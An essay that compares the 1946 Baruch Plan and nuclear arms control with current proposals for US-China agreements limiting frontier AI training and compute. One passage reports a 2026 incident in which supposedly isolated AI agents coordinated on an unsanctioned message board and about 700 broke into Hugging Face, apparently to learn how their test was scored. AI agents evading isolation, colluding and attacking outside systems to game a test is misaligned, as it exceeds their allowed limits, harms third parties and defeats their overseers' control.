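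The civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, as the consultants had found, but the technology is isolated from most other military activity, so an inspector at a reactor learns little about tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe use this to explain why many countries accepted inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The treaty is an imperfect comparison with 1946 because it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and its inspectors did not need to survey whole countries for ore. But the comparison suggests that the trade-off was so severe in 1946 largely because one side had the bomb and the other was hiding its attempt to build one.

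### What each government wanted from the bomb

The United States had demobilised quickly, and its remaining forces could not have defended Europe against a Soviet invasion, so many officials wanted the bomb as a deterrent. Some also expected it to give them leverage in diplomacy, although Byrnes found by late 1945 that it did not help him with Moscow. Groves and other opponents of international control argued that the country could give up the bomb only under an enforceable ban on war itself, which they largely thought impossible.

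Few officials feared an arms race enough to set these reasons aside. Most looked no more than about ten years ahead and expected the United States to keep its lead. The Air Force thought the Soviet Union would not have a fleet of heavy bombers for many years, and some physicists, notably Edward Teller, believed the United States could build a hydrogen bomb far more powerful than the atomic bomb.

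Stalin made the decisions on the Soviet side. He had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Stalin did not seem to fear the bomb's destructive power, and thought he could catch up or compensate with conventional forces. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb", and added that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his either. Gromyko was relying on memory in old age, but his account is consistent with Stalin's actions.

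Stalin's cables from late 1946, described in the historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* for the Wilson Center, suggest that the Soviet negotiating position on verification shifted slightly. On 12 October Skobeltsyn warned Molotov and the secret police chief Lavrenti Beria that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 28 October Stalin told an American journalist that strict international control was necessary. Molotov, who was in New York, then asked to add permanent control with "special inspection bodies" to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin approved this on 9 November.

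This was a real change in the Soviet position, but probably a tactical one. Molotov suggested it because the Americans were attacking his silence on control. The inspection bodies would have belonged to the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. Nothing in Holloway's account suggests that Stalin considered stopping the bomb programme. He wanted to deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly, and a coherent alternative to the Baruch Plan helped him do that.

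### The dispute over the veto

Baruch and his delegation spent much of the summer of 1946 on the veto. The consultants had left enforcement out of their plan to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union, according to a history by OSTI, the US Department of Energy's scientific information office.

Acheson, Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought the dispute over the veto made no strategic difference. If the Soviet Union broke the treaty and started building bombs, the only sanction likely to stop it would be war, and the other countries could go to war without a Security Council vote. A violation that serious would also end cooperation in the UN, with or without a veto. Wallace wrote that once countries had ratified the treaty, the question of the veto "becomes meaningless".

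The argument works best for a violation by a great power. If a smaller country had broken the rules, economic sanctions might have been enough, and a permanent member could have vetoed them to protect an ally. A veto over routine inspections would also have mattered a great deal, but Gromyko had given up that demand by December. The two sides were then still divided over the veto on punishment, which would have made little difference if a great power had broken the rules, the case they feared most.

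Both sides still had reasons not to give way. Baruch had told the American public so often that the veto issue was vital that he had little room to compromise. The Soviet Union was heavily outnumbered at the UN. When Baruch resigned in January 1947, Truman called the ten-to-nothing vote "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". Soviet officials could see from that vote how a majority would treat them if they had no veto.

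Other mistakes made the talks more hostile. Molotov sounded conciliatory when he arrived in New York in October 1946, and American officials expected mild criticism at most. He then attacked the plan in the General Assembly and called Baruch "conceited" and "short-witted". Baruch had wanted the American proposal to include general disarmament, but the final version left it out, which let the Soviet Union propose it instead. These mistakes don't explain why Stalin wanted a bomb or why Washington wanted to keep its own.

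### A sincere offer or propaganda?

Most historians think Baruch's offer was sincere, but Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, considers it an "obvious propaganda ploy". The foreword to the congressional study *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan "an early, serious attempt" at international control, though the study was intended to help Congress prepare for new arms talks with Moscow.

Part of the disagreement disappears when one looks at particular people and dates. Zaidi and Dafoe find every indication that the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants thought their plan could work. Baruch was probably sincere too, in that he would have welcomed Soviet acceptance of his version. By the autumn, however, he and other American officials were making sure that Moscow would take the blame if the negotiations failed.

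The best test of American sincerity would be the response to a Soviet concession. The nearest thing to one was Molotov's proposal for inspection bodies, but within a few weeks Baruch was pressing for a vote on his own terms. That suggests he had stopped looking for an agreement, although the Soviet proposal was vague enough to justify some doubt. The Gromyko Plan deserves the same suspicion, because historians believe that Moscow never expected the United States to accept it and proposed it for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

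### The risks of cooperation

The ninth lesson is that trying to cooperate can itself do harm. American officials worried that talks would expose their secret uranium purchases or reveal how few bombs they had. Technical details might have helped Soviet scientists, who in 1946 were struggling to build their first experimental reactor and to separate uranium on a large scale. Talks also raised public hopes that the administration might disappoint, and reminders of what the bomb could do might have made Americans less willing to fight. Byrnes also offended Britain and France by dealing directly with Moscow in December 1945.

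The Soviet Union risked more than the United States did, because inspectors would have learned where Soviet mines and plants were, which could have helped the United States attack them. Greater openness might also have weakened the Soviet regime at home.

Zaidi and Dafoe do not rank these risks, but most of the serious ones would have come from carrying out an agreement. Negotiating was much less risky. Neither country slowed its atomic programme during the talks, so the American fear that diplomacy would hold back weapons work proved wrong.

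### Preventive war

Zaidi and Dafoe's tenth lesson is that even extreme violence can win support as a solution. Between 1945 and 1949, some Americans and Britons, including the American generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, wanted to use force to stop the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had been a pacifist, wanted the United States to threaten war. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed that the United States threaten to use atomic bombs on Soviet atomic plants unless Moscow accepted the Baruch Plan.

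The government did not adopt the idea. The public was tired of war, and many officials thought that alliances and economic aid could contain the Soviet Union. The United States also lacked the means. It had 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 a year later, and its planners struggled to choose targets because they knew so little about Soviet facilities. A strike would probably have led to a general war in which the Soviet army occupied much of Europe. Public support for preventive war grew noticeably only after 1950, by which time the Soviet Union had the bomb.

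The talk of attack also matters to the dispute over inspection, because the Baruch Plan's survey and inspections would have given American target planners much of the information they lacked. Soviet secrecy therefore had a military purpose as well as a political one.

### Could different circumstances have produced a deal?

Zaidi and Dafoe list five changes that might have made international control possible, and call them "distant counterfactuals". One is a successful American strike on the Soviet Union, or some other way of forcing it to stop developing nuclear weapons. This might have prolonged the American monopoly, but one country would have held control, and the United States lacked the means to carry it out.

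In another counterfactual, policymakers look much further ahead and worry more about an arms race. Greater fear would have made a deal more valuable to both sides, but it would also have made each side more afraid of being cheated and so more demanding about inspection. Bush and Stimson were both alarmed about the bomb in 1945, but they proposed very different safeguards.

A milder US-Soviet rivalry in Europe and Asia would have helped more directly, because each side would have had less to gain from secret weapons and less reason to fear attack. But most of the early Cold War would have had to go differently for the rivalry to be milder.

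The Soviet Union might also have settled for a junior position in the world. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Vladislav Zubok, who speculated that this could have happened if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945. This is the only one of the five possibilities that a single event could have brought about, and it has some theoretical support. According to a summary by the New Books Network, Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) that uncertainty after a change of leader can make arms control possible between adversaries. But Stalin's successors would have inherited a bomb programme already under way, and the United States would still have had the only bombs.

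Finally, a balanced exchange would have been easier to find if the two countries had been equal in both nuclear and conventional forces. Later history supports this possibility the most, since the superpowers reached their main arms agreements after both had built large arsenals. Those agreements limited weapons or banned certain types, which is easier to verify than abolition. Coe and Vaynman point out that a limit of a hundred warheads needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter far more when nobody else has any. In 1946, however, the Soviet Union could have reached nuclear equality only by building its own bomb or persuading the United States to disarm first.

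## How far do the lessons hold for AI?

Zaidi and Dafoe's 2021 paper lists seven ways AI differs from the atomic bomb and four ways the 1940s differ from the present. Most of these differences still hold in December 2026, but events have weakened a few, and one was doubtful from the start.

### The differences listed in 2021

States paid for and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, so Truman could have ordered the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford to close. Private companies were developing most AI when Zaidi and Dafoe wrote, and they still are. A government that signed a treaty would have to make firms like OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek stop profitable work.

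Zaidi and Dafoe also described AI as more widely used than early nuclear technology, with lower barriers to entry. AI use has spread further since then, but few organisations can develop the most advanced models, because doing so takes thousands of specialised chips. The leading developers are close in capability. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimated in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. By comparison, the American atomic monopoly lasted four years.

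AI is less open than it was in 2021. In November 2026, according to The Quantum Insider, a startup proved a long-standing conjecture in quantum computing with an Anthropic model that the public cannot use. A government therefore can't judge a rival's progress only from the models the rival has released. China has partly moved toward openness. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI.

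Verification is a doubtful difference between AI and the nuclear weapons of 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe wrote that nuclear developments are easier to check from outside, citing nuclear tests and deployments of intercontinental missiles. But nobody had such missiles in 1946, and the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had given up on inspection as the main safeguard. Zaidi and Dafoe were in effect comparing AI now with nuclear weapons after decades of satellites and treaties.

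Checking AI also looks more feasible than it once did. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a University of Oxford report, concludes that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would need special-purpose hardware in the data centres and a separate facility, trusted by both sides, that could check records without revealing their contents. Other uses of AI would be much harder to verify, for political as well as technical reasons.

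Two of the remaining differences make an agreement harder. A country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can reliably retaliate after an attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe saw no comparable plateau for AI, and none has appeared since. They also expected AI accidents to be harder to prevent than nuclear accidents, because AI systems are complex and adaptive. Under a plan modelled on the ADA, the international laboratory could lose control of its own system. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows how to make very advanced AI safe, "including regulators or an international standards body".

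### A warning, but no Hiroshima

In 2021 the accident risks from AI could seem theoretical or fantastic, and Zaidi and Dafoe warned that governments might have to act before anyone saw the harm. An incident in July 2026 made the risk more concrete. During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored.

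OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who is one of the people behind the Plan A proposal discussed below, treats it as a real-world loss of control. That seems fair, since the agents coordinated in ways their developer had not allowed. Hiroshima left little room for disagreement about what an atomic bomb does to a city, but people can accept that the break-in was a loss of control and still disagree about what more capable systems would do.

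The political response has been correspondingly smaller. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Two months after the break-in, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The break-in may have helped bring about that agreement, but the timing alone is not enough to show this.

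### Washington and Beijing in late 2026

Zaidi and Dafoe judged that the great powers of 2021 had a much less zero-sum relationship than the United States and the Soviet Union had, and knew more about each other. The talks of 2026 give this some support. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) quotes both governments' statements from the September summit in Washington. The two countries set up the incident channel and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange due by November. The American statement uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the term does not refer only to systems that surpass humans.

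The United States and China had settled few details of their AI alert channel. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Two days later, at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi Jinping urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

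None of this limits what either country may build. The United States and the Soviet Union had gone further within six months of Hiroshima, when they backed a UN commission to work out a system of control, but they never agreed on one. The lack of a plateau could also make relations more hostile, because each government has reason to fear that the other's next advance will be decisive.

### The dispute over the analogy

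Some scholars reject nuclear policy as a model for AI because the technologies differ in so many ways. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argued in June 2025 that nuclear non-proliferation is the wrong framework for AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) lists the usual objections from other critics: AI is a general-purpose technology, it is digital and hard to detect, private groups do much of the research, experts disagree about the risks, and nobody knows how fast it will develop.

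Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, and found that many use it in ways that do not require AI to closely resemble nuclear technology. Some borrow concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into a theory in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Others use nuclear history to warn about what will not work, or to show that governments have taken radical proposals seriously before.

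This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the comparison is useless, but it does not refute Horowitz and Kahn. A nuclear policy can teach something even if it is the wrong framework for AI, and Hatz counts finding out that a policy won't transfer as a lesson. The review also selected works that engage with nuclear history in order to advise on AI, so it can show how they use the analogy but not whether the analogy improves their advice. Using it to make a radical proposal respectable, for example, is useful only if the proposal is good.

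Some of these works go well beyond Zaidi and Dafoe. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues revive the Acheson-Lilienthal idea of international control for emerging technologies. The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, an advocacy group, takes the 1946 proposal as its model for an AI treaty. Zaidi and Dafoe draw lessons about how officials, experts and the public behave when governments consider such schemes. They do not conclude that a body like the Atomic Development Authority would work for AI.

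In a 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, as Hatz summarises it, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that today's rivals will likewise reject an AI plan that locks in one country's lead. They add that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other, and that an AI agreement is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

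The order of concessions in 1946 supports the point about fairness, but Stalin was already determined to build a bomb, so a fairer plan might have failed too. An unequal offer is likely to be refused, but making it equal removes only one of the obstacles to agreement.

### Chips and uranium

Most proposals for controlling AI concentrate on compute, the specialised chips and data centres that train and run models. Like uranium as the consultants of 1946 understood it, chips are essential, scarce and physical. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because a country may find uranium under its own soil, while advanced chips come only from a few very complex factories.

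MIRI's proposal applies the consultants' rule for uranium mines to chips. Scher and colleagues would prohibit keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A larger unmonitored cluster would be a violation regardless of how its owner used it.

The planners of 1946 were wrong about how rare uranium was. With chips, the greater danger is that developers will need fewer of them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to train a model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 10²² a little over four years from now. A single invention can also reduce the number suddenly. Scher and colleagues report that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by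 a factor of about seven.

The comparison fails most clearly once a model has been trained. A bomb uses up its uranium or plutonium, and a second bomb needs more. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who obtains it can copy at almost no cost. Running the copies still takes chips, but far fewer than training did, and controlling the chips used for training doesn't remove copies that already exist. Scher and colleagues therefore want training to stop before it produces a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, they write, governments would also have to control how people run models, which would take more invasive monitoring.

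### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China to halt progress towards superintelligence, AI much better than humans at every mental task. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the ban would cover new models on the scale of some already public in 2025, though people could keep using existing ones. Because better algorithms could make up for fewer operations, the agreement would also restrict research, which they call regrettable but necessary.

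The proposal describes five stages as a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. The two countries would begin by making joint declarations and sharing limited information about their chips. They would then open secure channels and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, including the location and capacity of data centres but not model weights or algorithms. Next they would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them. The ban would take effect only in the fourth stage, and the countries would use the fifth to solve the safety problems. The incident channel and the understanding on military decisions resemble parts of the first two stages, though neither government has adopted the rest.

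Both countries would therefore disclose information before giving up any capability. This order is more balanced than the Baruch Plan's. But each side could use the other's list of data centres to choose targets, and neither could take back its list if talks collapsed at the third stage.

The limits themselves would affect the two countries differently. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the United States would lose its technological lead. Yet American companies could keep using the models they already had, while Chinese companies with weaker models could not train larger ones to match them. Unless the United States shared its models, Beijing might see this as the kind of frozen advantage Boudreaux and colleagues warn about.

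Monitoring would be intrusive, at least at first. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices that show whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one. Governments would also interview researchers and use intelligence agencies to find hidden chips. The proposal concedes that verification could leak sensitive information. This risk is greater for AI than for nuclear reactors, because the same data centre may serve banks, hospitals and the armed forces.

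A country could leave after twelve months' notice, but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment. A government that left to build superintelligence would have strong reason to refuse. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built bombs despite sanctions. They mention other ways to hold a country to the agreement, including placing important data centres in third countries or fitting chips with switches that let the other side disable them. The first option resembles the ADA's plan to spread its plants among nations, except that the host could confiscate the equipment but would have no claim to it.

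### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) describes a scenario in which the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040, while AI development continues at a controlled pace. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, each country would first declare its compute. The whole world would then pause new training runs while governments negotiated. When training resumed, the leading companies would have to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models.

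| | MIRI's draft agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| First concession | Declarations and limited data on chips | Public declaration of compute |
| First limit on training | After both sides have tested verification | A pause before they agree the full terms |
| Research | Bans work that advances towards superintelligence | Makes AI research public |
| Main cost to the United States | The chance to extend its lead | The lead itself |
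| Response to a breakdown | Sanctions, then stronger measures | Each side can destroy the other's compute |

Under Plan A, the leading country would give up its advantage early, whereas under the Baruch Plan it would have done so late. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a blogger who contributed some writing to the plan, argues that China would accept partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Persuading Washington and the American companies would be harder, because they could restart training if the deal failed but could not make published algorithms secret again.

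Both countries would move almost all their AI chips to licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors could inspect them. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a country using the remaining 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The necessary monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. In a separate summary, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99 per cent of relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that the hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars.

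Scher and colleagues point out that the danger depends on the absolute number of hidden chips, not the percentage. A country with the equivalent of a million H100s could hide 15,000 of them within that 1.5 per cent, more than 900 times the number MIRI would allow outside monitoring. The same hidden cluster would matter more under MIRI's ban than under Plan A, which would leave the other country a large, legal AI industry with which to respond. The estimate of a decade also depends on algorithms improving slowly, and publishing them would help cheats as well as honest companies.

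If research were public, inspectors would have fewer technical secrets to discover, but they would still learn where each country's compute was and how to attack it. In Coe and Vaynman's theory, this exposure can make a deal impossible. Under Plan A, countries would accept the exposure and try to make it mutual, so that each could destroy the other's compute if it was willing to lose its own. The AI Futures Project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

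This would deliberately create the mutual vulnerability that Boudreaux and colleagues consider a condition of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would be stable only while both countries had about the same amount to lose and neither could protect its data centres. A country with a hidden reserve or an economy less dependent on AI might be tempted to strike first.

A collapse could also leave the world worse off than if there had been no deal. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that the race after a breakdown would be much faster and more dangerous. That added danger would matter little if the present course were 99 per cent likely to end in human extinction, but it would matter a lot if the risk were 10 per cent and a shortage of compute would otherwise have kept progress slow. Forethought presents mutually assured compute destruction as the solution, so the plan relies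 heavily on an arrangement that no country has tried.

Plan A also gives little detail on how the parties would make decisions. Its supporters envisage no global regulator; each country would regulate its own companies, and the United States and China would raise the permitted level of AI capability together. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, objects that it describes monitoring and mutual destruction in detail but includes almost nothing on decision procedures. If only one government thought the next level was safe, the other would have to accept the risk, block the increase or threaten both countries' data centres.
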